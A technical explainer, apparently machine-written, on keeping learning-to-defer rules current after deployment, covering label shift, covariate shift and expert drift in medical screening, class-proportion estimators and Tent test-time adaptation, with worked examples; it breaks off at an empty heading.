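# Updating learning-to-defer policies after deployment

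## How a deferral rule works and why it goes out of date

Learning to defer means training a system to choose, for each case, between a model's own answer and an expert's. The expert is usually a person and sometimes a larger model, and either can be wrong. Madras and colleagues introduced the problem in 2018, according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025). The part of the system that decides who answers is called the deferral rule. Developers usually fit it once, on past cases, and leave it unchanged after deployment, which makes it a static rule. It goes out of date as the cases and the experts change.

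Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a deferral rule with two thresholds. A model first scores each mammogram between 0 and 1 for signs of cancer. It clears mammograms below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. The team chose the thresholds on one set of German screening data and tested them on exams from two sites that were new to the model. On those exams, a single radiologist found 87.2% of the cancers that screening had detected and correctly cleared 93.4% of the healthy women. The model alone reached 84.6% and 91.3%, while the combined system reached 89.8% and 94.3% and correctly cleared 63.0% of the exams without a radiologist. The simulation used past exams and assumed that nobody overrules a confident model, so it measures the routing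 but gives little evidence of how radiologists would behave with such a tool.

### The optimal rule

Those thresholds depend only on the model's confidence. The best possible rule also takes account of the radiologist. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved what it looks like when every error costs the same: defer when the expert's probability of being right on this input is at least the model's highest class probability. With x for the image, Y for the correct answer and M for the radiologist's answer, the system defers when

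P(M = Y | x) ≥ max over y of P(Y = y | x).

If each consultation has a fee c, the rule subtracts c from the left side. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) derived this version in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* for two already trained models, the second of which costs more to run.

Suppose the model puts 0.92 on "healthy" and 0.08 on "cancer", and radiologists get 95% of images like this one right. Without a fee, the case goes to the radiologist because 0.95 is higher than 0.92. A fee of 0.05 lowers the radiologist's 0.95 to 0.90, so the model keeps the case. Comparing expected costs gives the same answer, since keeping the case costs 0.08 and handing it over costs 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. In real screening, a missed cancer is far worse than a false alarm. Mozannar and Sontag's general formulation accounts for this by giving each kind of error its own cost and comparing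 expected costs instead of probabilities. The rule can favor the radiologist even over a model that reads the image perfectly, because the radiologist may have information that the model lacks, such as earlier scans or the woman's history.

Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that a plain confidence threshold does as well as the optimal rule if the expert errs at the same rate on every input. For a radiologist who is right 95% of the time on all images, with the same fee of 0.05, the optimal rule is to defer whenever the model's top probability is 0.90 or less. This threshold is the radiologist's accuracy minus the fee, so if that accuracy falls to 90%, the right threshold becomes 0.85. A system still using 0.90 would then defer cases with a top probability between 0.85 and 0.90, where consulting the radiologist is no longer worth the fee.

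### Fitting the rule

The two probabilities are unknown, so developers estimate them from past cases that include an image, the correct answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together by treating "defer" as an extra class. For each training case, their loss pushes up the score of the correct class and, if the expert was right, the score of "defer" as well. They proved that if the scores minimize this loss on average, deferring whenever "defer" scores at least as high as every real class is the optimal rule. Developers can instead fit the rule afterwards, on a fixed model. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network on the first model's output probabilities to predict how much more likely the second model was to be right than the first, and deferred when the prediction exceeded the fee.

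Joint fitting lets the model specialize. In Mozannar and Sontag's toy example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and a simple classifier trained by itself fails to separate the classes in either group. Joint training lets the classifier leave the larger group to the expert and learn the other one properly. Fitting afterwards loses this gain, but it produces a separate component that an operator can later refit without changing the model. Joint fitting also has a drawback for anyone who wants to update one side of the inequality, because its estimate of the expert's accuracy may not be a valid probability. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) traces this to the symmetric form of the loss, which treats "defer" like any other class. An output of 0.6 for "defer", for example, gives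 an expert accuracy of 1.5. The paper's asymmetric loss keeps the estimate between 0 and 1.

### What moves each side of the inequality

Google's mammography model shows how a threshold can go out of date. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set the model's thresholds on data from 2016 and ran it silently at 12 London screening sites from late 2023. The model was an independent reader with no deferral rule, but a deferral threshold would age in the same way. In the first weeks, the model would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The threshold no longer fitted, but the model still ranked cases well, scoring a breast with cancer above one without about 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues point to newer machines,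 human readers who had become more specific, and a different mix of cases. These changes affect different terms of the inequality.

**Label shift** is a change in class proportions while the inputs typical of each class stay the same (this definition and the next two follow *From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The proportions can differ widely between sites. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 27 of 103 masses from Emory University were malignant, compared with 36 of 78 in the test set from Duke and 447 of 449 in a third collection.

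Label shift changes the model's expected accuracy on an image, and usually the expert's too, because a radiologist's accuracy on an ambiguous image is an average over the classes it might belong to, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose 1% of screened women have cancer and the model correctly gives an image a 10% chance of showing it. If the model labels the image healthy, its expected accuracy is 0.90. On such images the radiologist recognizes 80% of the cancers and 90% of the healthy cases, for an expected accuracy of 0.89, so the rule leaves the image with the model. If the share of women with cancer doubles to 2%, Bayes' rule raises the chance of cancer for the same image to about 18%. The model's expected accuracy falls to 0.82 and the radiologist's only to 0.88, so the image should go to the radiologist, but a static rule still compares 0.90 with 0.89 and leaves it with the model.

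Jitkrittum and colleagues observed this kind of uneven change between two image classifiers. They trained both on data with 500 pictures in some classes and 50 in others, then tested them with all classes equally represented. The larger network was more accurate on the rare classes. A rule that used only the smaller network's confidence could not take advantage of this, while a rule fitted afterwards on the difference between the two networks sent rare-class pictures to the larger one and scored higher.

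A change of population can also make a worthless rule look safe. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, asked eight vision-language models whether slices of brain scans showed a tumor or other gross abnormality, and how confident they were. One model, InternVL2.5-8B, was right about 95.7% of the slices from healthy volunteers, so it would have met a 5% error limit there without referring any to a clinician. It flagged 42.3% of the glioma patients' slices that contained a lesion or treatment-related change. For all eight models, the correlation between stated confidence and correctness had opposite signs in the two groups, though for a couple of them it was close to zero. The two collections differ in more than the share of tumors (only the patients' scans have the skull removed), so this is not pure label shift, but the results are still a reason not to carry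 a threshold from one population to another.

Under **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs changes, but the correct answer for a given input keeps the same probabilities. If the expert also reads each image as before, neither the model's nor the expert's chance of error on a given image changes, so the optimal rule stays the same. But a deployed rule only approximates the optimal one, and the approximation is poorest on images that were rare in the training data and have now become common. New scanners cause this kind of shift. In the older data of Kelly and colleagues, the model recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, setting a separate threshold for each of three devices cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

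A new scanner may change the correct answer for a given image as well as the mix of images, since the same grey pattern could indicate a tumor on one machine and dense tissue on another. Partly for this reason, *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) distinguishes changes in image acquisition from changes in the patient population.

The correct answers can change, which is usually called concept shift. For example, a hospital may adopt new criteria under which an image that counted as negative last year is now positive. The model's accuracy then changes, and so does the radiologist's, unless the radiologist switches to the new criteria on the same day. The images may look the same as before, in which case comparing old and new inputs yields no corrective signal, according to *Available Guardrails* (2026).

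**Expert drift.** The expert's accuracy changes over time while the task stays the same, so only the left side of the rule changes. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) add a time index to that side, P_t(M_t = Y | x), and leave the model's side as it was. A radiologist may tire during the morning and recover after lunch, or improve over months of practice. Most of the field ignored this drift until recently. According to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), all earlier methods assume constant human performance. A change of staff is a more abrupt version of the same problem. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) note in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* that standard methods need training data that every expert has labeled, and that a new set of experts can mean costly retraining.

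### What a running system gets to see

Whether anyone can correct a stale rule depends on the feedback received after each decision. The table lists the main possibilities for the screening case.

| Feedback | After the model keeps a case | After the radiologist takes a case |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The correct answer and the radiologist's answer | The correct answer and the radiologist's answer |
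| Bandit | Whether the model was right | Whether the radiologist was right |
| Selective | Nothing | The correct answer |
| Late | Any of the above, after months or years | Any of the above, after months or years |
| None | The image only | The image and a reading that nobody has checked |

Full feedback takes up a lot of radiologists' time, since they have to read even the cases that the model could have handled. A silent trial like the one in London comes close to full feedback for a while, because the model and human readers both read every mammogram.

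Bandit feedback shows the outcome of the action taken but not of the alternative. With only two classes, learning that the model was wrong also reveals the correct answer, but not what the radiologist would have said. To find that out, the system must sometimes hand the radiologist a case that its current policy would assign to the model. This is called exploration, and it makes the immediate decision somewhat worse.

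Many medical systems get feedback on only some of their cases. When a radiologist finds something suspicious, further tests show whether the finding was right, but when the model clears a woman, she goes home and the system gets no label. Mou and colleagues assume a similar limit on what their system learns about the expert. It observes whether the expert was right only on the cases it deferred, and between deferrals it reuses the last result it observed. A system that seldom defers may therefore fail to detect when a tired expert has recovered.

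Labels can also come too late to help. Kelly and colleagues needed 39 months of follow-up to establish which women in their older data had cancer, including cancers found between screening rounds or at the next round. When they reviewed the London thresholds after about two weeks, they did not yet have these outcomes, so they used the recall rate instead. This substitute is workable but ambiguous, because a rise in recalls can mean either that the threshold is too low or that more of the women have cancer, and the two call for different responses.

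### Measuring the loss and the recovery

Two measures describe how well an updated rule performs. Both use a loss for each case, for instance 1 for a wrong final answer plus any consultation fee.

Regret is the learner's total cost minus the total cost of a stated comparison rule over the same period. If regret grows more slowly than the number of cases, the average gap to the comparison rule shrinks towards zero. A learner can have low or even negative regret against the best fixed rule while conditions drift and both perform badly. A more demanding comparison is the oracle rule, the best rule available to someone who knew the true accuracies at every moment. Jitkrittum and colleagues use "regret" in a related sense, for the expected extra cost per case over the optimal rule, and they show that each misrouted case adds exactly the difference in expected cost between the two options. In the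 earlier example with the fee, sending the case to the radiologist by mistake adds 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02. A stale rule therefore adds little cost on close calls and does most of its harm on inputs where the expected costs of the two options have moved far apart.

Share recovered answers a more practical question, namely how much of the avoidable loss the adaptation has removed:

share recovered = (static cost − adapted cost) / (static cost − oracle cost).

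Suppose the static rule has a loss of 0.30 per case, the adapted rule 0.24 and the oracle rule 0.20. The avoidable loss is 0.10 and adaptation removes 0.06 of it, so the share recovered is 60%. Over 10,000 cases, the adapted rule's regret against the oracle is 400, compared with 1,000 for the static rule. The share is negative if adaptation increases the loss. For example, an adapted loss of 0.33 gives −30%. The share becomes unreliable when the static rule is already nearly optimal. If the static loss is 0.21 and the oracle loss is 0.20, an error of 0.005 in measuring the adapted loss changes the share by 50 percentage points.

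The calculation needs the right oracle and all three costs, measured on the same cases with the same fee. One oracle in Jitkrittum and colleagues' paper uses the correct label of each case, so it picks out exactly the cases where the first model errs and the second does not. No rule that uses only probabilities can match that, so a share computed against this oracle would be too low. More often, the oracle figure is missing. In one of Mou and colleagues' image-classification tests, a rule that follows the expert's drift reaches 93.70% accuracy, and a rule that ignores time reaches 90.38%. Adaptation gained 3.32 points, but the comparison includes no oracle rule, so the share recovered is unknown.

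## Re-estimating class proportions and resetting thresholds (from 2002)

Label shift is the easiest of these changes to correct because only the class proportions change. An operator can estimate the new proportions from unlabeled cases and adjust the model's outputs arithmetically, without retraining. The standard procedure, which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published in 2002, predates research on learning to defer and corrects only the model's side of the deferral rule. The expert's side needs a separate correction, which is largely missing from work on class proportions.

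### Correcting a probability

Let p(y) be the proportion of class y in the training data and q(y) its proportion among the new cases. Suppose the model's probability p(y | x) for an image x was right for the old population. For the new population, Bayes' rule gives

q(y | x) = q(x | y) q(y) / q(x).

Under label shift, images of each class look the same as before, so q(x | y) equals p(x | y). Bayes' rule for the old population turns this into p(y | x) p(x) / p(y). Substituting,

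q(y | x) = [q(y) / p(y)] × p(y | x) × [p(x) / q(x)].

The last factor is the same for every class, so it cancels when the results are scaled to sum to 1. The correction therefore multiplies each class probability by the ratio of that class's new proportion to its old one, then rescales.

Suppose positives rise from 10% to 30% of cases, and the model gives one image a 7% chance of being positive. The ratio of new to old proportions is 0.30/0.10 = 3 for positives and 0.70/0.90 = 0.778 for negatives. Multiplying the model's probabilities, 0.07 and 0.93, by these ratios gives 0.210 and 0.723, which sum to 0.933. The corrected chance that the same image is positive is 0.210/0.933 = 22.5%, about three times the original estimate.

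With two classes, the correction never changes the order of the cases, so an operator can get the same result by leaving the scores alone and moving the thresholds. With the earlier expert, who is right 95% of the time at a fee of 0.05, the system defers whenever the probability of a positive is between 0.10 and 0.90. After the rise to 30%, those probabilities correspond to raw scores of 0.028 and 0.70, which become the new thresholds.

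### Estimating the proportions from unlabeled cases

The new proportions are usually unknown, and counting the model's predictions gives a biased estimate. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia model trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it labels 5% of patients positive. Because pneumonia was rare in the training data, the model probably misses some of the uncertain cases, so the true rate may be higher than 5%.

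If a screening model flags 70% of positives and 5% of negatives, it flags 11.5% of all cases when 10% are positive. When 30% are positive, it flags 24.5%, so the share flagged underestimates the new proportion of positives by 5.5 points.

**Expectation-maximization.** The 2002 procedure starts with the old proportions as its estimate and repeats two steps until the estimate stops changing. The first step corrects every new case's probabilities with the current estimate, using the formula above. The second averages the corrected probabilities over all cases to get the next estimate.

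Suppose the screening model gives only two scores, 0.61 for flagged cases and 0.034 for the rest, which are the correct probabilities when 10% of cases are positive. In the new data, 24.5% of cases have the higher score, so the average score is 17.5%, which is the first estimate of the new proportion of positive cases. Correcting the scores for this proportion and averaging again gives 23.1%. Further rounds give 26.3% and 28.1%, and the estimates converge to 30%. Each round uses only the model's outputs, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the size of the images.

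The procedure searches for the class proportions that make the new data most probable. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) proved that this objective is concave, so the search can't get stuck at a false peak. But the procedure uses the model's probabilities as they are, so they need to be calibrated, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated.

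The usual repair, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's raw class scores by one number chosen on held-out data. Alexandari and colleagues found that the average prediction for a class can still be systematically higher or lower than the true share of that class. To correct this bias, they added one adjustable offset per class and called the method bias-corrected temperature scaling. They also used the model's average prediction on held-out data as the old proportion. If the model predicts 12% positives on average where 10% are positive, the old proportion is set to 12%. Otherwise the procedure would estimate a shift even when nothing had changed.

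The test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with new class proportions drawn at random. With 8,000 cases and the most extreme shifts, the median squared error of the estimated ratios was 0.0080 without calibration, 0.0069 with temperature scaling and 0.0002 with the class offsets. Correcting the predictions with the estimates made with class offsets raised accuracy by about 5.8 percentage points under the most extreme shifts, 2.1 under moderate ones and 0.8 under mild ones.

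Their medical test used retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, 73% of them healthy in the original data. When they resampled the test set to 50% healthy, the full method raised accuracy by 3.8 to 4.7 percentage points, depending on the number of calibration images. At 90% healthy, it raised accuracy by 3.6 to 3.7 points. Without calibration, the gains were about 2 points at 50% healthy and 1.5 points at 90%, so calibration accounted for about half of the benefit or more.

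**Inverting the confusion matrix.** Lipton and colleagues' estimator does not need calibrated probabilities. It starts from the model's confusion matrix, which records how often the model predicts each class for cases that truly belong to each class. Under label shift these rates stay the same, so the share of each prediction in the new data is a known mixture of unknown proportions:

q(predicted = i) = Σ over y of p(predicted = i | y) × q(y).

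Each class has one such equation, and solving them together gives the new proportions. In the screening example, the flagged share is 0.245 = 0.70q + 0.05(1 − q), so q = (0.245 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05) = 0.30. Epidemiologists had used a similar correction since the 1960s. Lipton and colleagues added error bounds and showed that the correction works with any classifier, even a biased or inaccurate one.

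The method assumes that the change is pure label shift, that every class in the new data appeared in training, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible if the model flags positives and negatives at different rates. If those rates are close, the estimate is still very sensitive to error. For a model that flags 30% of positives and 25% of negatives, the divisor is 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of 20 points in the estimated proportion. Similarly, Lipton and colleagues' general bound on the squared error shrinks in proportion to the number of labeled and unlabeled cases (apart from logarithmic factors) and grows with the inverse square of the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, which is zero if the model cannot tell two classes apart.

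Which estimator is better depends on calibration. In the CIFAR-10 test with 8,000 cases and extreme shifts, a version of matrix inversion that uses the model's probabilities had an error of 0.0009. The error of uncalibrated expectation-maximization was almost nine times as large, but after calibration with the class offsets, it fell to about a quarter of inversion's. On the retina images, with 500 images for calibration and a shift to 50% healthy, inversion had more than three times the error of expectation-maximization.

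Not needing calibration is less of an advantage for deferral than it seems, because a deferral rule has to compare the model's probability with the expert's and so needs calibrated outputs anyway. Lipton and colleagues used their estimated ratios to retrain the classifier with reweighted examples, but reweighting has less effect on deep networks than one would expect. The alternative is to apply the ratios to the model's outputs, and Alexandari and colleagues warn that this can lower accuracy if those outputs are not calibrated.

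**Incremental updating.** *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) uses a four-step procedure that replaces averages of probabilities with counts of labels.

1. Select the cases on which the model is most confident and count its predicted labels. These counts give a first estimate of the proportions.
2. Take the remaining cases in order, from the most to the least confident.
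3. Correct each case's probabilities with the current estimate, choose the most probable class, and add that label to the count before moving to the next case.
4. Use the final count to correct all cases once more, and count their labels again.

Only the top label matters, so the probabilities need not be exact as long as the correction puts the right class first. But the procedure assumes that the model is accurate and highly confident about most cases. On CIFAR-10 with moderate shifts, 2,500 held-out images and bias-corrected calibration, the procedure's mean squared error was 0.00057, versus 0.00123 for expectation-maximization and 0.00147 for a regularized form of matrix inversion. With no calibration and extreme shifts, matrix inversion was clearly the best of the three.

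A good network easily separates the classes in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, the handwritten digits that Zhang and colleagues also used. Deferral matters most where the classes overlap, and there a count of top labels can be badly wrong. The screening model above never gives a case a high probability of being positive, so the initial count under the default cutoff would include no positives. Because the correction multiplies by the estimated proportion, an estimate of zero stays at zero.

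Zhang and colleagues are also less optimistic than Alexandari and colleagues about using the estimates. Under extreme shifts, correcting the model's predictions raised accuracy slightly but lowered average recall (the share of each class that the model finds, averaged over classes). Under milder shifts, it made no significant difference to accuracy. Recall can fall even when the corrected probabilities are right, because if a class has become rare, the most accurate policy is to predict it less often, and the model then misses more of its members. A deferral rule that weighs the harm of such misses still needs probabilities that fit the current population.

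### How many cases an estimate needs

In the screening example, 100 new cases give the flagged share a standard error of 4.3 points. Dividing by 0.65 raises this to 6.6 points for the proportion of positives, so an estimate of 30% could easily come from a true value of 20% or 40%. That error falls to 2.1 points with 1,000 cases and 0.7 with 10,000. These figures assume that the operator knows the 70% and 5% rates exactly. In practice, those rates are estimated from a limited set of labeled cases, which adds more error.

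Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, used estimated ratios to build prediction sets without accounting for this uncertainty. These sets are lists of candidate labels that should contain the correct one 90% of the time. With 100 labeled and 100 unlabeled cases, they contained it noticeably less often, even though the ratio estimates were right on average. To fix this, the researchers put a confidence interval around each entry of the confusion matrix and each predicted share, then keep every combination of ratios consistent with all of these intervals. They use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the lowest and highest possible ratio for each class. The resulting ranges are never wider than those from an earlier method that carries the intervals through the matrix inversion.

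Li and colleagues also tried the method on nuImages, a driving-photo dataset, with Singapore as the old population and Boston as the new one. Prediction sets built with the true class ratios still fell short of 90% coverage, probably because the two cities differ in more than class proportions. The wider sets built from the confidence ranges exceeded 90%, but Li and colleagues attribute part of this to slack that happens to absorb the other differences. That slack shrinks as the sample grows, so a larger sample gives less protection against shifts in anything other than class proportions.

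When there are too few cases to estimate the new class proportions, an operator may still have an outside figure, such as a regional infection rate. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) gives a test of whether incoming outcomes support a correction based on that figure. For each labeled case, the operator divides the corrected probability of the outcome that occurred by its old probability, and keeps a running product of these ratios. The earlier case, which the correction raises from 7% to 22.5%, contributes 0.225/0.07 = 3.21 if positive and 0.775/0.93 = 0.83 if negative. If the old probabilities are right, the ratio averages exactly 1, and the chance that the product ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%. The operator can therefore check after every case and adopt the correction once the product passes 20.

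Choi's guarantee also holds when the operator chooses which inputs to label, as long as the choice does not depend on the outcome. This suits deferral, where outcomes may arrive only for deferred cases. The operator must fix the correction before seeing the outcomes used to test it. The old model must also be well calibrated, because otherwise the product can grow without any shift. A correction of the wrong size can still pass the test, because passing shows only that it predicts better than no correction. Choi tested the method in simulations that predict a continuous quantity, so its performance on classification and deferral is unknown.

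### Proportions that keep moving

All these estimators treat the new cases as one batch with fixed class proportions. In an outbreak the proportions may change every week, so a batch from the past month may combine weeks with different proportions and no longer match current cases.

Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, track the proportions case by case. Applying matrix inversion to a single case gives an estimate that is right on average but useless alone. In the screening example, a flagged case gives (1 − 0.05)/0.65, or 146% positives, and an unflagged one gives (0 − 0.05)/0.65, or −8%. If 24.5% of cases are flagged, these values average to 30%. The method must therefore average over recent cases. A longer window reduces the noise but makes the estimate slower to react to changes.

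Their algorithm chooses the window using an existing method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy observations. Roughly, this method maintains running averages that began at different times, and relies on long ones while the proportions are stable and short ones when they change. For each new case, the algorithm corrects the model's probabilities with the current estimate of the proportions and makes a prediction. After predicting, it turns the case into a single-case estimate and passes that to the tracking method.

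Baby and colleagues measure regret against a model corrected with the true proportions at every moment. Apart from factors for the number of classes and the quality of the confusion matrix, the main term in their bound grows as

T^(2/3) × V^(1/3),

where T is the number of rounds and V is the total movement of the proportions, summed over classes. One jump from 10% to 30% positives contributes 0.4 to V, since both classes move by 0.2. If that is the only change, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. If the proportions keep moving at a steady pace, V grows along with T, and the average regret never disappears. The algorithm does not need to know V in advance, and Baby and colleagues proved that no other method can have a better worst case, up to logarithmic factors.

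In their experiments on images and text, the approach often improved accuracy by 1–3%. An earlier method, from *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022), updates the model's own parameters as cases arrive. It gives a similar guarantee but requires a loss function that is convex in those parameters, which rules out decision trees and most neural networks. Baby and colleagues also found that it needs more data than reweighting the outputs. In a deferral system, the operator can also undo reweighting immediately if the estimate looks wrong.

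Two later papers extend the expectation-maximization procedure. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) starts from a probability distribution over possible class proportions and has one version for batches and another for streams. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) extends the procedure to labels that are not classes and analyzes shifts that combine label shift with covariate shift.

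### Correcting the expert's side

None of these methods deals with an expert, whose expected accuracy also moves under label shift. With M for the expert's answer and Y for the correct one, the average over classes described earlier is

P(M = Y | x) = Σ over y of P(M = y | Y = y, x) × P(Y = y | x).

If the expert reads each kind of case as before, label shift changes only the class probabilities. The operator therefore has to recompute the expert's average accuracy, weighting the accuracy on each class by its corrected probability.

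Take the case that the model scored at 7%, and an expert who is right on 95% of positives and 75% of negatives. With no consultation fee, the comparison looks like this:

| | Chance of a positive | Model's accuracy (answering "negative") | Expert's expected accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 7% | 0.930 | 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.75 × 0.93 = 0.764 | Keep |
| After, both sides corrected | 22.5% | 0.775 | 0.95 × 0.225 + 0.75 × 0.775 = 0.795 | Defer |
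| After, only the model's side corrected | 22.5% | 0.775 | 0.764 (out of date) | Keep (wrong) |

The expert is better at recognizing positives, so a rise in positives makes the expert more accurate on this case and the model less accurate. A one-sided correction accounts only for the drop in the model's accuracy.

In this example, correcting the model's side prevents the largest losses, and correcting the expert's side as well improves the closer decisions. For this expert, the fully corrected rule defers cases with raw scores from 0.064 to 0.80. A rule with only the model's side corrected wrongly keeps cases with raw scores from 0.064 to about 0.074 and from about 0.66 to 0.80. Each of these mistakes lowers expected accuracy by at most 4 or 5 points. The static rule does far worse. It keeps a case with a raw score of 0.20 and calls it negative, which is now right only 51% of the time, while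 the expert would be right 85% of the time.

Those closer decisions also depend on a good estimate of the proportions. The model should defer the 7% case once positives reach 28% of the population. At 27%, it should keep the case, because its accuracy would be 0.800, against 0.790 for deferring. An estimate from 1,000 cases has a standard error of about 2 points, so it cannot reliably distinguish 27% from 30%. If the true proportion is 30%, a wrong decision on this case lowers expected accuracy by only 2 points.

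**One "defer" score is not enough.** Re-averaging requires the expert's accuracy on each class, which many fitted deferral rules do not contain. At best, the "defer" score in Mozannar and Sontag's method gives the expert's overall accuracy on an image in the old population, which is 0.764 here. A second expert who is right on 40% of positives and 79.1% of negatives also has an expected accuracy of 0.764 before the shift. After the shift, the second expert's accuracy is 0.40 × 0.225 + 0.791 × 0.775 = 0.703, so the model should keep the case, whereas it should defer to the first expert.

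Reweighting the "defer" score like the class scores does not help, because deferral is not a class of cases and has no old or new proportion. Developers can avoid the problem by using the training data to estimate the expert's accuracy separately for each class. These estimates are less precise for rare classes. If 100 of 1,000 training cases are positive, an observed accuracy of 95% on positives has a margin of error of about 4 points. For the 7% case, an error of that size would change the expert's expected accuracy by about 1 point, half the margin that decides the case.

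The correction also assumes that the expert's accuracy on each class stays the same when the proportions change. This assumption is less safe for a person than for a fixed model. Lipton and colleagues mention research in which people classified an item differently depending on the other items they saw with it. A radiologist who starts to expect more cancers may recognize more of them but raise more false alarms. If accuracy went from 95% to 97% on positives and from 75% to 65% on negatives, the expert's expected accuracy on the example case would be 0.722, and the model should keep the case after all. An operator would need a fresh sample of the expert's answers with confirmed outcomes to check whether the old class accuracies still hold. The model's side of the correction can similarly do harm when the change is not label shift.

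### Experiments with models that abstain

The experiments closest to deferral under label shift use models that abstain on cases they are likely to get wrong, without passing those cases to anyone. Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018), in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, compared several rules for choosing these cases, with and without the expectation-maximization correction.

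Two of the tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative and telling cats from dogs, with cats as the negatives. Positives made up 50% of the training data but 33% of the test data. The measure was sensitivity, the share of positives found, at a threshold that correctly classifies 99% of the negatives. Without abstention, sensitivity was 35.7% for the reviews and 33.2% for the cats and dogs. The table gives the results when the model abstains on 30% of cases.

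| Rule for choosing the cases | Reviews, uncorrected | Reviews, corrected | Animals, uncorrected | Animals, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest estimated gain in sensitivity | 62.3% | 70.7% | 56.2% | 61.4% |
| Scores closest to 0.5 | 44.3% | 55.5% | 41.3% | 52.3% |
| Separate threshold for each predicted class, fitted on old data | 69.8% | 58.7% | 61.5% | 52.9% |

The first two rules gained between 5 and 11 points. With two classes, the correction doesn't change the order of the cases, so it cannot improve sensitivity on a fixed set of cases. The whole gain came from choosing better cases to set aside, the part of the experiment most relevant to deferral. When only 15% of cases were set aside, the gains shrank to between 2 and 5 points.

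The third rule lost 9 to 11 points because its thresholds came from a search on the old data and no longer suited the corrected probabilities. With 15% set aside, the same rule gained 4 to 5 points from the correction, so the mismatch does not always hurt. Still, an operator who corrects the probabilities should also refit any threshold that came from a search on the old population, because correcting only one of the two can be worse than leaving both alone.

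The third task was grading diabetic eye disease. To create a shift towards sicker patients, the team used each healthy image once, each mild one twice, each moderate one five times and each severe one eight times. They measured agreement with the correct grades using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and penalizes larger errors more. Without abstention, the correction raised kappa from 0.732 to 0.782. When the model abstained on the 30% of images with the lowest top probability, kappa was 0.779 without the correction and 0.834 with it. Abstaining added about 0.05 with or without the correction, and nearly all of the correction's benefit came from better grades on the images the model kept.

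These experiments cover only half of the deferral problem, because they exclude the cases that the model sets aside and so have no expert whose accuracy could change with the class proportions. They also include no comparison with a rule that knows the true proportions, so it is unknown how much of that rule's gain they recover.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested the two-sided correction with human experts. A first test could use CIFAR10H, an existing collection of human labels for CIFAR-10 images, which Mozannar and Sontag used to build one of their experts. Resampling those images by class, as the estimation papers do, would show how much routing quality each half of the correction recovers when the errors are human. It would not show whether people judge differently when the class proportions they see change. Testing that would require people to label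 a new series of cases in which positives gradually become more common.

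## Adapting the model on incoming cases (from 2020)

Correcting for new class proportions leaves the model unchanged, which is not enough when the images change. For example, a hospital's new scanner may cause the model to misread cases of every class. Test-time adaptation changes the model during use, using only the unlabeled cases it receives. According to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), the large majority of these methods address covariate shift. Under covariate shift the optimal deferral rule stays the same, so an operator mainly needs the model's probabilities to become accurate again on the new images. Most adaptation methods are instead designed to produce more correct answers, and many make the probabilities less reliable.

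### How Tent updates a model

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, described a method that much later work builds on. It changes only the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network on a common scale. Such a layer takes a feature x (one of the network's internal measurements of an image) and computes

x′ = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, while γ and β are a scale and an offset learned in training. A deployed network normally keeps all four fixed, but Tent computes μ and σ from each incoming batch. If a new scanner produces brighter images that raise a feature's average from 2 to 5, Tent subtracts 5 instead of 2, which removes the change before it reaches the next layer.

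Tent also adjusts γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, to lower the entropy of the predictions. The entropy of one prediction is

H = −Σ over y of p(y | x) × log p(y | x).

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally probable and zero when one class has probability 1. With two classes and natural logarithms, a prediction has an entropy of 0.61 at 70% confidence, 0.33 at 90% and 0.06 at 99%. Wang and colleagues chose this objective because predictions with low entropy are more often right.

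1. Pass a batch of, say, 64 images through the network, computing new values of μ and σ at each normalization layer in turn.
2. Output the predictions for this batch.
3. Calculate the entropy of the predictions and how it would change with each γ and β.
4. Move every γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy.
5. Use the new γ and β for the next batch.

The network could reach zero entropy on a single image by putting all probability on the class it already favored. Tent makes this harder by lowering the entropy of many predictions at once through shared parameters.

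### Accuracy and calibration

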